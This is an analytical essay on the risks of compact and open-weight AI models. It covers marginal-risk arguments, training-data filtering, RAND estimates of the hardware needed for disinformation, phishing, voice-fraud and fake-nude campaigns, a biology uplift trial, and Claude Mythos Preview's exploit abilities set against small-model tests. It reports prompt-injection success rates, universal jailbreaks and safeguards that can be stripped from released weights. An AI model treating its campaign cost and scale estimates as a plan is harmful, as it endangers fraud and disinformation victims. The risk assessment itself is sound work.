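The inference is reasonable for the model as Meta released it, but it doesn't fully cover cybersecurity. Poor tool use and stopping too early were among the weaknesses that limited gpt-oss, and Meta trained Muse Glimmer to use tools reliably, recover from failed commands and finish long tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, gpt-oss-20b scored 60.7% and Muse Glimmer 76.0%, each according to its developer. Repairing software is different from breaking into a network, but OpenAI's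 reassuring result from 2025 doesn't necessarily apply to a compact model made a year later.

Meta did test risks to ordinary users, including prompt injection. Attacks on Muse Glimmer succeeded 28.4% of the time, compared with 25.6% for Gemma 4 31B and 40.3% for Qwen3.6-27B. For someone who lets a local agent read email and run commands, prompt injection is a more immediate danger than biological weapons.

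Releasing weights is riskier for Meta's larger models. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) says the model reached the company's "high risk" threshold before safeguards and was at "moderate or lower" risk after them. In August 2026 Zuckerberg promised to release the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2. Users could remove the safeguards, so the pre-safeguard rating would be more relevant to such a release.

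### The case for marginal risk and its limits

Meta argued that Muse Glimmer was unlikely to enable new threats because larger open-weight models, such as Kimi K3, were already more capable in biology and chemistry. OpenAI made a similar argument for gpt-oss. Both relied on marginal risk, the harm a release makes possible beyond what existing models and tools already allow:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

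If a criminal can already download an equally capable model, withholding another one protects nobody and deprives everyone else of its benefits. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) bases its recommendations on this idea. It reserves the most demanding tests and monitoring for open models more capable than the best closed ones, and proposes simpler evaluation and self-governance for models well below that level. Nearly all compact models would fall into the lightest category.

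How much risk a release adds depends on what counts as already available. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates comparisons with a world without modern AI from comparisons with the most dangerous existing models, and finds that developers are inconsistent in saying which they use. The added risk also depends on the attacker's equipment. Someone who can rent a server gains nothing in biology from Muse Glimmer, since Kimi K3 is better on every test in Meta's table. But Kimi K3 needs the memory of about 44 gaming cards. For someone who has one card and wants to avoid a hosting company, the alternatives to Muse Glimmer are models like Gemma and Qwen. Muse Glimmer beats both on two of the six tests, by 0.6 and 4.4 points, but these margins are small and may be due to chance.

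Small increases can add up. Suppose novices could do serious harm with a model that scored 80 on some test. The best available model scores 50, and companies release any model that raises the best score by no more than 2 points. Fifteen releases that each add 2 points would bring the best score to 80, although every company followed the rule. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario and says that companies or regulators first need a stable limit on tolerable risk. Wallace and colleagues give a similar warning in OpenAI's study.

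Kimi K3, an open-weight model, scores more than seven points above GPT-5 on Epoch's index. A company that compares its release with the best open-weight model can therefore now justify publishing a model stronger than the best closed models of August 2025. The index measures general ability, so the increase in danger could be larger or smaller than the increase in score.

Those who favor judging models by marginal risk can reply that total risk would rise anyway. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says a fixed standard could handicap a developer while others continue with weaker safeguards, although it concedes that comparisons with a changing baseline can lead to "risk creep". A more capable model also need not cause more harm if companies fix software flaws faster and DNA suppliers screen orders more carefully.

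These replies are weaker for OpenAI, Google and Meta than for a small developer that can't influence anyone else, because the three companies' choices affect what competitors consider normal. The forum post *marginal risk is bs* objects that "everyone else is doing it" is a poor excuse for endangering people, and that reasoning this way makes cooperation harder. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* adds that accidental harms, such as bad health advice, probably grow with the number of users. A popular free model can therefore cause new harm even if an equally capable one already exists.

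Marginal risk is useful for estimating what one release would change, but it is a poor basis for deciding how much total risk is acceptable. A developer can use it together with a fixed upper limit. OpenAI's High threshold could serve as that limit, but outsiders cannot tell whether it is changing as long as OpenAI keeps the details private.

### Removing dangerous knowledge before release

A developer can reduce the risk by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a joint experiment involving the UK AI Security Institute, tested this on models with 6.9 billion parameters, well within the compact range. It filtered out text related to biological threats, then measured how well the resulting models resisted hostile fine-tuning. It found filtering roughly ten times as effective as protections added after training.

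Casper, who took part in the filtering experiment, says that the best methods applied after training usually withstand only a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning, or a couple of hundred at most. He still describes the experiment as a "proof of concept".

Casper and colleagues report that filtering the data took less than 1% of the computation used to train the model. For gpt-oss-120b, the same share would be at most 21,000 chip-hours, or about $42,000 at $2 an hour. The larger drawback was that the filter also removed many harmless documents, which a company that wants its model to help biology students might not accept.

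OpenAI had less success with gpt-oss, for which it reused the filters from GPT-4o and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. Its researchers found no clear loss of biological ability compared with o4-mini, which had not had the same reduction. Half of a dataset may be enough to learn most of what it contains. Casper and colleagues take the contrast with *Deep Ignorance* as a sign that results depend on the details of the filter. They also say that developers often publish too little about how much data they removed to allow precise comparisons.

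Even a model trained on well-filtered data can process dangerous material that a user pastes into the prompt or a search tool finds. And if Meta removed material on biological threats from Muse Glimmer's training data, an attacker could download Qwen instead, so filtering would protect the public only if most developers did it.

### A large open model with no refusals

Safety practices are uneven among large models. In August 2026 the nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on offensive cybersecurity and on biology that could serve both medicine and weapons. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not complete the cybersecurity test on it. SaferAI judged GLM-5.2 only a few months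 behind Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in these fields. Z.ai had published no safety framework for the model.

The lack of refusals matters most for people without the skill to alter a model, since a determined attacker could have removed the refusals anyway. GLM-5.2's ability is the greater concern because it is far closer to the frontier than compact models are. Withholding Muse Glimmer or gpt-oss-20b would therefore do little to stop someone who can rent the hardware to run GLM-5.2. A hosting company could at least notice suspicious use and close the account, which isn't possible when someone runs Muse Glimmer at home.

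Closed models have safety failures too. The research group Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, prompts that reliably get around a model's refusals, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, though their developers can still patch the models. Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, argues that open models also help defenders, and his company used GLM-5.2 to defend itself against an attack in July 2026. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI considers this benefit overstated, because hospitals can't change their tactics within a week the way ransomware groups can.

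## A RAND researcher's estimate of harm possible on consumer hardware

Arguments about open weights mostly concern the strongest models that anyone can download, but Puri (2026), a researcher at the American policy research organisation RAND, studied much weaker ones. *Small models, big threats* estimates how much computing it would take to run campaigns of disinformation, fraud and fake sexual imagery with freely available models of under 30 billion parameters. Puri found that nearly all of these campaigns could run on consumer hardware. Rules that restrict only large amounts of computing would therefore miss them.

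Puri tried to quantify an existing worry about small models. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) had listed them among five developments that challenge what it calls the "Big Compute" paradigm, in which governments concentrate on a few powerful models in large, traceable data centres.

### A tenfold fall in size

Puri downloaded results for more than 5,000 open models from a Hugging Face leaderboard. Every model had taken the same six tests of reasoning, mathematics, knowledge and instruction following, and he averaged each model's six scores. He then picked five score levels between 30% and 50%. For each level and date, he took the models that scored higher and found the size that a quarter of them fell below. For a score of 35%, that size dropped about tenfold in a year.

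A score of 35% is modest, since the best model on the leaderboard averaged 52%. The method also depends on which models people upload. If developers publish many small models in one month, the figure drops even if the smallest capable model is no better than before. Puri acknowledges that developers may also have tuned their models to the tests.

The data are also old. The preprint dates from January 2026, but the newest Llama models in it came out in December 2024, so its "past year" probably ended in the first half of 2025. The tenfold figure is therefore a poor guide to the current rate of progress. The age of the data does little to weaken the rest of the argument, because small models have improved since then. Puri generated the text in his simulated campaigns with Phi-2 and Mistral 7B, both from 2023, and a 2026 model of the same size writes better at about the same cost per token.

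### What a campaign would cost to run

A disinformation campaign could consist of a thousand posts or a million, so an estimate needs a realistic scale. Puri took the scale from past cases. He split each campaign into pieces of text, images and audio, measured what each piece costs to generate on an Nvidia V100, a data-centre chip from 2017, and added the pieces up:

required speed = total computation for all the text, images and audio ÷ time available

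He made the same calculation for memory bandwidth.

| Campaign | Past case | What the models have to produce | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spear-phishing (deceptive emails to chosen people) | Ubiquiti, a maker of network equipment, lost over $46 million in 2015 | 2,500 to 25,000 texts of 100 to 500 tokens, and two images | 15 to 30 days |
| Disinformation | 13,000 automated accounts posted about 65,000 tweets around Britain's referendum on leaving the EU | 50,000 to 100,000 posts of 50 to 100 tokens | 15 to 30 days |
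| Voice-cloning fraud | Phone scams that imitate someone the victim knows | One spoken reply in a live conversation | 1 to 2 seconds |
| Fake nude images | DeepNude, a 2019 program | 75,000 to 150,000 images | 50 to 100 days |

Nobody knows exactly how long the posts would be or how large a model the attacker would need, so Puri used a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer repeatedly picks each uncertain number at random from its range and calculates the cost. He reported the range that covers 95% of the results. He then multiplied the upper end by ten, to allow for extra work such as researching the victims, and divided the lower end by ten, to allow for more efficient software.

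A single V100, or the M2 Ultra chip in an Apple desktop computer, covered much of each range. Ten V100s together exceeded every upper estimate. Puri says such a cluster would cost "mere thousands of dollars on eBay".

The largest version of the disinformation campaign consists of 100,000 posts of 100 tokens each, or 10 million tokens. An RTX 5090, a newer gaming card, would write them all in 46 hours if it ran Gemma 4 31B at 60 tokens a second, and would use about $4 worth of electricity. Spread over 15 days, the campaign needs fewer than 8 tokens a second, and Bonsai 27B runs faster than that on an iPhone.

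Voice fraud is more demanding because the victim would notice a long pause. The software has to transcribe what the victim said, compose an answer and speak it in the cloned voice within about two seconds. Puri's estimate covers one conversation, so a gang holding many at once would need more hardware.

### Why a lower limit would catch legitimate users

A government could respond by lowering its compute limits to cover these campaigns. Puri compared the campaigns with five ordinary uses of AI and reported that every ordinary use needed more computing than any of the campaigns. Lowering the limits would therefore restrict companies and universities before it stopped any of the campaigns.

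His own figures don't quite support that. A language model performs about two operations per parameter for each token. In his simulation, the smallest disinformation campaign uses a 2-billion-parameter model to generate 2.5 million tokens, and the largest uses a 30-billion-parameter model to generate 10 million. I used these figures to calculate the range in the fourth row below. The other rows are Puri's estimates.

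| Work | Computation, in trillions of operations |
|---|---|
| Transcribing calls for a 20-seat call centre, 8 hours | 10 to 100 |
| Screening a 1,000-person company's email for phishing, 8 hours | 100 to 1,000 |
| Recognising objects from a self-driving car, 4 hours | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| Disinformation campaign, before the tenfold margins | 10,000 to 600,000 |
| Predicting the structures of 559 proteins | 100,000 to 1 million |
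| Training a recommendation system once | 1 million to 10 million |

In Puri's estimates, the campaign needs more computing than the call centre or the email filter, but part of the difference comes from an arithmetic error in the email estimate. Puri multiplies 1,000 employees by 100 emails and 100 tokens and gets 800,000 tokens, but the answer is 10 million. The corrected figure is about 10,000 trillion operations, the same as for the smallest version of the campaign.

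A weaker version of the policy conclusion still holds. Harmful and ordinary uses need similar amounts of computing, so no compute limit can separate them. A limit strict enough to block the smallest disinformation campaign would also block half a day of object recognition for one car. Compute limits work better against harms that grow with scale, and Puri accepts that they would help against mass surveillance or swarms of automated drones. Compute limits were designed for very large models, and legal thresholds for training compute are far higher than any amount in this table.

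### Where computing is not the obstacle

Puri measured whether the hardware is sufficient, not whether the campaigns would succeed. He concedes that nobody has fully proven that models under 30 billion parameters are good enough to carry them out, but he expects that such models soon will be if they aren't already.

Two of his four cases happened before useful language models existed. Criminals deceived Ubiquiti's staff in 2015 with emails they wrote themselves, and the referendum botnet ran without a model like Mistral 7B. A shortage of text evidently did not stop either group. The botnet needed 13,000 accounts, each posting about five tweets, and a platform that left them open. The fraud needed employees who could approve transfers, banks that carried them out and accounts to receive the money. In his spear-phishing estimate, Puri assumes the attacker already has access to the company's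 email accounts, but gaining that access may be the hardest part of the crime.

A better graphics card does little to supply any of these things. Direct measurements of which step limits such campaigns are hard to find, but accounts, distribution and money laundering are all plausible candidates. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), also published by RAND, models how the number of people who want a dangerous AI ability grows as its price falls, until controls on access become too expensive to enforce. Export controls and cloud rules delay that point. Sytsma recommends using the delay to protect the scarce inputs that turn an ability into harm, since governments may still be able to control those when they can no longer control the models. The framework is theoretical, but it suits fraud well, because a bank that delays a suspicious transfer protects its customer whether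 a person, Claude or Gemma wrote the email.

Still, cheap text generation lets a fraudster write fluently in a language he barely knows, tailor each message to its recipient and keep up conversations with hundreds of people who reply, all of which used to require staff.

### Evidence on small models that deceive people

The best evidence that a compact model can persuade people comes from a 2025 study by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues. According to Puri, they found that open models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human comparison group and as persuasive as many larger models. This fits the disinformation case, since a larger model would add little to the campaign. But the study tested single messages that participants were given to read, whereas a social media post first has to reach people and hold their attention.

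The evidence on images and voices is older and supports the same conclusion. In one experiment, people recognised fake faces made by a model with under a billion parameters only about 60% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. In another, listeners caught about 60% of synthetic voice clips made with similarly lightweight models. Neither experiment involved a live call from a supposed relative, where panic might make the victim less careful but personal questions might expose the fake.

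The phishing evidence is weaker for compact models because it comes from a study of Claude 3.5, a closed frontier model, whose emails worked as well as those of human experts. Puri argues that several open models with under 32 billion parameters have since overtaken Claude 3.5 on Chatbot Arena, now called LM Arena. That ranking is based on users' votes, which are poor evidence of how well a model writes phishing emails. Still, it is plausible that a compact model can now do what a frontier model did in 2024, given that compact models lag by about a year.

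Crime statistics are of little use for judging the size of the models criminals use, because reports of fraud and scams rarely name the model. The FBI recorded $2.9 billion in losses from business email fraud in 2023, and a quarter of the American adults McAfee surveyed had encountered an AI voice scam or knew someone who had. Puri's appendix describes voice cloning as "affecting" about 25% of Americans, which overstates the survey's finding, because one victim can have many acquaintances. McAfee sells protection against online fraud, so it has an incentive to report large numbers.

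A provider has some advantage against this kind of misuse, but less than against requests for weapons. A phone scam script can look much like an ordinary sales call, so a filter that checks one request at a time will often let it through. But a provider can see when one account has asked for thousands of similar scripts. OpenAI has closed the accounts of state-linked hackers who used its models, and Puri expects such measures to make offline models more attractive to criminals.

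### Abuse imagery

Sexual imagery is the clearest case of serious harm from small models. DeepNude, which turned photographs of clothed people into fake nudes, used a variant of a lightweight image model that ordinary hardware could run. People downloaded it more than 95,000 times within a week of its release. Its original page closed, but copies appeared elsewhere. Criminals have since used such images to extort money from the people in them. Image generators differ from the language models in phones and laptops, but developers lose control of both in the same way once people download them.

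The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material and has it removed, publishes the most detailed counts of illegal imagery. Its *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* records 4,586 realistic AI-generated images in 2025, about 1% of all the abuse images the charity acted on that year. AI-generated videos rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,440 in 2025, according to The Independent's *Criminals using AI to create ‘frightening’ number of child sexual abuse videos* (2026). Analysts found 6,310 still images in the first half of 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026).

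These counts cover only what analysts found, which may differ a lot from what offenders made, since images that an offender makes and keeps on his own computer may never be counted. The Internet Watch Foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) gives a combined total of 8,029 images and videos for 2025, 14% more than in 2024. Almost everything in the 2024 total was a still image, so the number of still images must have fallen by about a third in 2025 before rising again.

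The published totals also do not separate images made on personal computers from those made through online services, so they don't measure how much of the problem comes from local models. Online services clearly contribute. The charity found subscription sites that offered such content, and in January 2026 X restricted its Grok chatbot after people used it to sexualise pictures of women and children.

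British law also makes it a crime to adapt a model to make child abuse material or to pass such a model on, and developing one carries up to five years in prison. Police can therefore act before anyone shares an image, but they still have to find the person or the site.

### A trial with 153 novices

Many people think some harms require a stronger model, and biological weapons are the main example. Puri notes that designing a dangerous pathogen might take little computing, but an attacker would also need a laboratory to make it. The largest public experiment on whether AI helps with laboratory work found only weak signs that it does.

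*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. The participants spent eight weeks in the summer of 2025 in a real laboratory, working on tasks modelled on the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a type widely used in gene therapy. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to choose. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet but not AI tools. The other half could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

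The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) did so, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rate they actually observed, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Other results favoured the AI group:

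- 68.8% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.
- They completed that task about six days sooner.
- More of them reached each stage of the work in 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

An analysis designed after the trial combined all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. This result best fits a modest benefit, but it is still possible that AI gave no benefit or doubled the chance of success.

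The models often gave participants wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and a beginner could not spot the errors. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because sterile technique is easier to copy from a video than from written instructions. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

The trial used frontier models, but it has some bearing on compact ones a year later. Participants had access to models including OpenAI's o3, and the best compact model of April 2026 scored just below o3 on Epoch's index of general ability. If biological ability follows the same pattern, a novice with a gaming card in 2026 would get about as much help as these participants did. That assumption is quite uncertain, and the trial is less informative about trained biologists, who can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question. Hong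 and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, partly because models and tools have improved since.

### The disagreement over biological weapons

Other RAND researchers are more pessimistic. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, concluded that existing models could already guide motivated users towards developing biological weapons. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because eight weeks of part-time work by paid volunteers is a limited test of what a determined person could learn in a year. But the volunteers also received a fully equipped laboratory and supplies, which an attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention. The disagreement is largely about how far good written advice can replace laboratory practice.

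Experts expect the risk to rise with the models' ability. In a 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if models achieved certain test results. These figures are informed guesses, since nobody has a record of such events to calculate from.

Developers act as if frontier models pose a real danger. Anthropic, for example, vets customers for Claude Mythos 5.2. According to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, by October 2026 developers, in their reports, and the risk teams of government AI institutes were treating a major biological, chemical or cyber attack using AI as a credible concern. OpenAI had expected gpt-oss to add little to the biological danger.

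There is still little evidence about open models. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one had gone through all four kinds of evaluation that the paper recommends, and most had gone through none. Each rating below therefore rests on a few studies, and several could change with a single good new experiment.

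| Harm | Ability it seems to need | Can a compact model supply it? | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake sexual images | An image generator that runs on ordinary hardware | Yes | Strong that it happens, but no figures on the share made locally |
| Disinformation posts | Short, persuasive text | Yes | Moderate for single messages, weak for the effect of a whole campaign |
| Voice-cloning fraud | Convincing speech and fast replies | Probably | Moderate for fooling listeners, weak for which models criminals use |
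| Spear-phishing | Tailored emails and believable replies | Probably | Weak, because the main studies tested a frontier model |
| Breaking into computer networks | Many reliable steps with software tools | Uncertain | Weak and dated, mainly OpenAI's 2025 tests of a larger open model |
| A novice making a virus | Accurate advice and practical skill | Perhaps a little | One randomised trial, too small to rule out a doubling |
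| A trained group making a biological weapon | Expert scientific help, plus a laboratory and materials | Unknown | Weak, mostly expert judgement |

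## Claude Mythos Preview and small models on the same software flaws

In OpenAI's 2025 tests of gpt-oss, no model could break into the hardest simulated networks without hints. By April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could take over a whole simulated network by itself. Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations because it was unusually good at finding software flaws and turning them into working attacks. Within two days, the security company AISLE replied that much smaller models, including one that runs on a laptop, could spot some of the same flaws. If AISLE was right, keeping Mythos Preview from the public protected people less than Anthropic claimed.

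### Why Anthropic held the model back

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working method of using it. An attacker needs both, but a defender often only needs to find the vulnerability, since a developer who knows where a flaw is can usually fix it.

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview found thousands of serious vulnerabilities in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was 27 years old and allowed an attacker to remotely crash a machine running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

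The exploits worried Anthropic more than the vulnerabilities did (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*). Anthropic's earlier model Opus 4.6 had turned known flaws in Firefox into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, it succeeded 181 times. Some Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning. Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for hacking. The ability came with general improvements in programming and reasoning, so other developers' models were likely to gain it too.

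Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It wanted them to find and fix flaws in their own code before criminals had a comparable model. It offered up to $100 million of free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. Anthropic said it would not release Mythos Preview generally, and that before releasing such models widely it needed filters that could block their most dangerous answers.

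Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws and the company was adding about 150 organisations. On 6 October, Anthropic introduced three levels of access that security teams can apply for.

Anthropic also had something to gain from the announcement, so tests by outsiders are better evidence than its own. Describing a model as too dangerous to sell freely is good advertising. Once their free credits run out, Glasswing participants pay $125 per million output tokens, two and a half times the price of Claude Fable 5.1.

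### A simulated attack in 32 steps

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network of about 20 machines, called "The Last Ones". A model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps, from exploring it to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. No earlier model had finished, and the next best, Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

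AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. It finished the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 for the earlier version, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. With so few attempts, that increase could be due to chance. But the newer version also finished a second simulation in 3 of 10 attempts, and the earlier version had never finished that one.

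OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI made the model generally available within weeks of Anthropic's announcement. O'Reilly's *Radar Trends to Watch* (2026) repeats a description of GPT-5.5 as "Mythos-like hacking, open to all". This is slightly overstated, because GPT-5.5 is a closed model and OpenAI can monitor its use.

Both simulations are easier than a real attack because they have no staff watching the network, no defensive software, and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. AISI could not say how the model would perform against well-defended networks.

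Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into an index. Most of the benchmarks measure how well a model builds exploits. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. This supports Anthropic's claims about exploits.

The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. In May 2026, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 large organisations was 262% above their 2025 average. But the organisations were searching much harder, partly with Anthropic's free credits, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same effort. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did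 better than the AI tools his team had already used.

### AISLE's test on smaller models

AISLE sells security products. Its AI system finds and repairs flaws in other people's software, so the company benefits if customers believe they can do without Mythos Preview. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, AISLE's founder and chief scientist, Fort, reports an experiment with two of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. He extracted the code containing each flaw and gave it to eight models in a single prompt, without any tools.

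One of the flaws was in FreeBSD, an operating system used mainly on servers, and would let an outsider take complete control of a machine. All eight models found it, including gpt-oss-20b, which uses 3.6 billion parameters per token and cost 11 cents per million tokens.

Of the eight models, only gpt-oss-20b, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3 32B clearly count as compact. The others include DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which is closed.

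The models did less well on the OpenBSD flaw, which takes several steps of reasoning to recognise. Fort also tested many models on a short piece of harmless code that looks like a classic vulnerability. Most of the older Claude models failed this test, which gpt-oss-20b passed. Fort first ran it in May 2025, though, and the newer Claude models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, pass it. His results do not include Mythos Preview.

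After Fort published these results, a reader named Chase Brower gave gpt-oss-20b the corrected version of the FreeBSD code, and the model still reported a flaw. Fort then tried the corrected code on seven of the eight models, most of them three times.

| Model | Size | Called the corrected FreeBSD code safe | Grade on the OpenBSD flaw | Recognised the harmless code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | Compact | 0 of 3 runs | C | Yes |
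| Gemma 4 31B | Compact | 0 of 1 | B+ | No |
| Qwen3 32B | Compact | 2 of 3 | F | In 3 of 4 runs |
| gpt-oss-120b | Needs an 80 GB card | 3 of 3 | A+ | No |
| Kimi K2 | Large | 0 of 3 | A− | Yes |
| DeepSeek R1 | Large | 0 of 3 | B− | Yes |
| Codestral 2508 | Not stated | 1 of 3 | D | No |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Not stated | Not tested | C+ | No |

Fort calls this pattern "jagged" because the ranking changes completely from one task to the next. Qwen3 32B correctly rated the FreeBSD flaw as critical but classified the faulty OpenBSD code as secure. None of the compact models fully explained the OpenBSD flaw. Only gpt-oss-120b did, and it is too big for a gaming graphics card.

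### What the small models did not have to do

Finding a flaw in a whole program requires deciding where to look, noticing the flaw and confirming that it is real. An attacker must also build an exploit. As Fort acknowledges, AISLE's main test covered only whether models noticed the flaw. He gave them the right piece of code, sometimes with a hint, and describes their results as an upper bound on how they would do in a fully automatic search.

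Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview the whole program and essentially asked it to find a vulnerability. The model ranked the files by how likely they were to contain one, and copies of it examined the files in parallel, running the program to check suspected flaws. A thousand such runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and found the 27-year-old flaw, along with several dozen other findings.

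False alarms are a bigger problem for AISLE's comparison than they may seem. In 13 of the 19 runs on the corrected code, the models reported a flaw that wasn't there. A program that answered "faulty" every time would also have scored eight out of eight on the original FreeBSD test. Most code is sound, so the value of a search depends heavily on how often the model raises an alarm over nothing:

share of alarms that are real = real flaws found ÷ (real flaws found + false alarms)

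Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, ten of them with a serious flaw. A model that catches all ten but also flags 5% of the sound functions raises about 510 alarms, of which 2% are real. At half an hour each, checking them would take an engineer more than six weeks of full-time work. If the model flagged only 0.1% of the sound functions, it would raise about 20 alarms, half of them real, and checking them would take about ten hours. The models' error rate on the corrected FreeBSD code was 68%. Their error rate on ordinary code would probably be much lower, because the corrected function closely resembles the faulty one and Fort's prompt encouraged the models to look for problems.

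Mythos Preview does much of this checking itself. Anthropic paid security experts to review 198 of the model's reports, and they agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. Epoch AI thinks the model's main practical advantages in finding flaws may be fewer false alarms and better judgement of severity, because these save human time.

Fort also asked the models how an attacker might exploit the FreeBSD flaw. Several gave plausible answers, but he did not test them, and none matched the solution in Mythos Preview's working exploit. He accepts that his experiments do not show that open models can find and exploit such a flaw by themselves.

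### Whether the surrounding system can do the searching

Fort responds to the objection about searching by arguing that the model doesn't have to do it. Software around the model can divide a program into small pieces, pass each one to a cheap model and use other tools to check the possible flaws it reports. This makes it affordable to examine all the code, whereas the user of an expensive model has to choose which parts to examine. He thinks the system matters more than the model, and points out that Anthropic's setup also ranks files and checks reports.

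AISLE's own system has found more than 180 vulnerabilities that outsiders confirmed, including all twelve that the developers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, fixed in one security release. But AISLE used many models for this work, including Anthropic's, so we can't tell from its record how much a compact model could have found. Anthropic's setup was quite simple and left most of the work to Mythos Preview, so much of the skill was in the model.

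The security engineer Niels Provos, who mentions no stake in AISLE's products, tested the same idea and described the results in an article for APNIC, the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region. Provos himself had added the faulty code to OpenBSD in 1998. He built a free search system called IronCurtain and ran it with GLM 5.1, an open-weight model from Z.ai. The system found an 18-year-old flaw in a widely used library without human help, though Provos then worked with Claude Opus 4.7 to establish how serious the flaw was. A search cost roughly $30 with either GLM 5.1 or Claude Sonnet.

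This is good evidence for Fort's general point, since anyone could download GLM 5.1 and it still found something new. But Provos's experience counts against compact models. He also tried a small distilled version of Qwen 3.5, which could not run the search at all, and he had to use GLM 5.1 on Z.ai's own servers.

A compact model can therefore recognise some serious flaws once something else has found the right place in the code. This helps developers check changes to programs they already know. A criminal running one on a single gaming graphics card would still need a way to find the right code and rule out false alarms, as well as a working exploit.

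### How far behind the large open-weight models are

Large open-weight models are much closer to doing all of this. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models. Most open-weight models the institute tested in 2025 were 6 to 10 months behind.

AISI used 70 short tasks and its simulated networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June, matched Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also rated GLM-5.2's hacking ability close to that of Opus 4.6. On "The Last Ones", a simulated network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks. On the simulated network it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5,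 which was seven months older and was not a frontier model even when it was released, so "4 to 7 months" somewhat understates DeepSeek V4-Pro's lag.

One attempt at the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

Neither comes close to fitting on a phone. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, according to SecureWorld's *Alert*, so its weights take 372 GB at 4 bits, 31 times the memory of an iPhone 17 Pro. Running it at home would require about twelve RTX 5090 cards.

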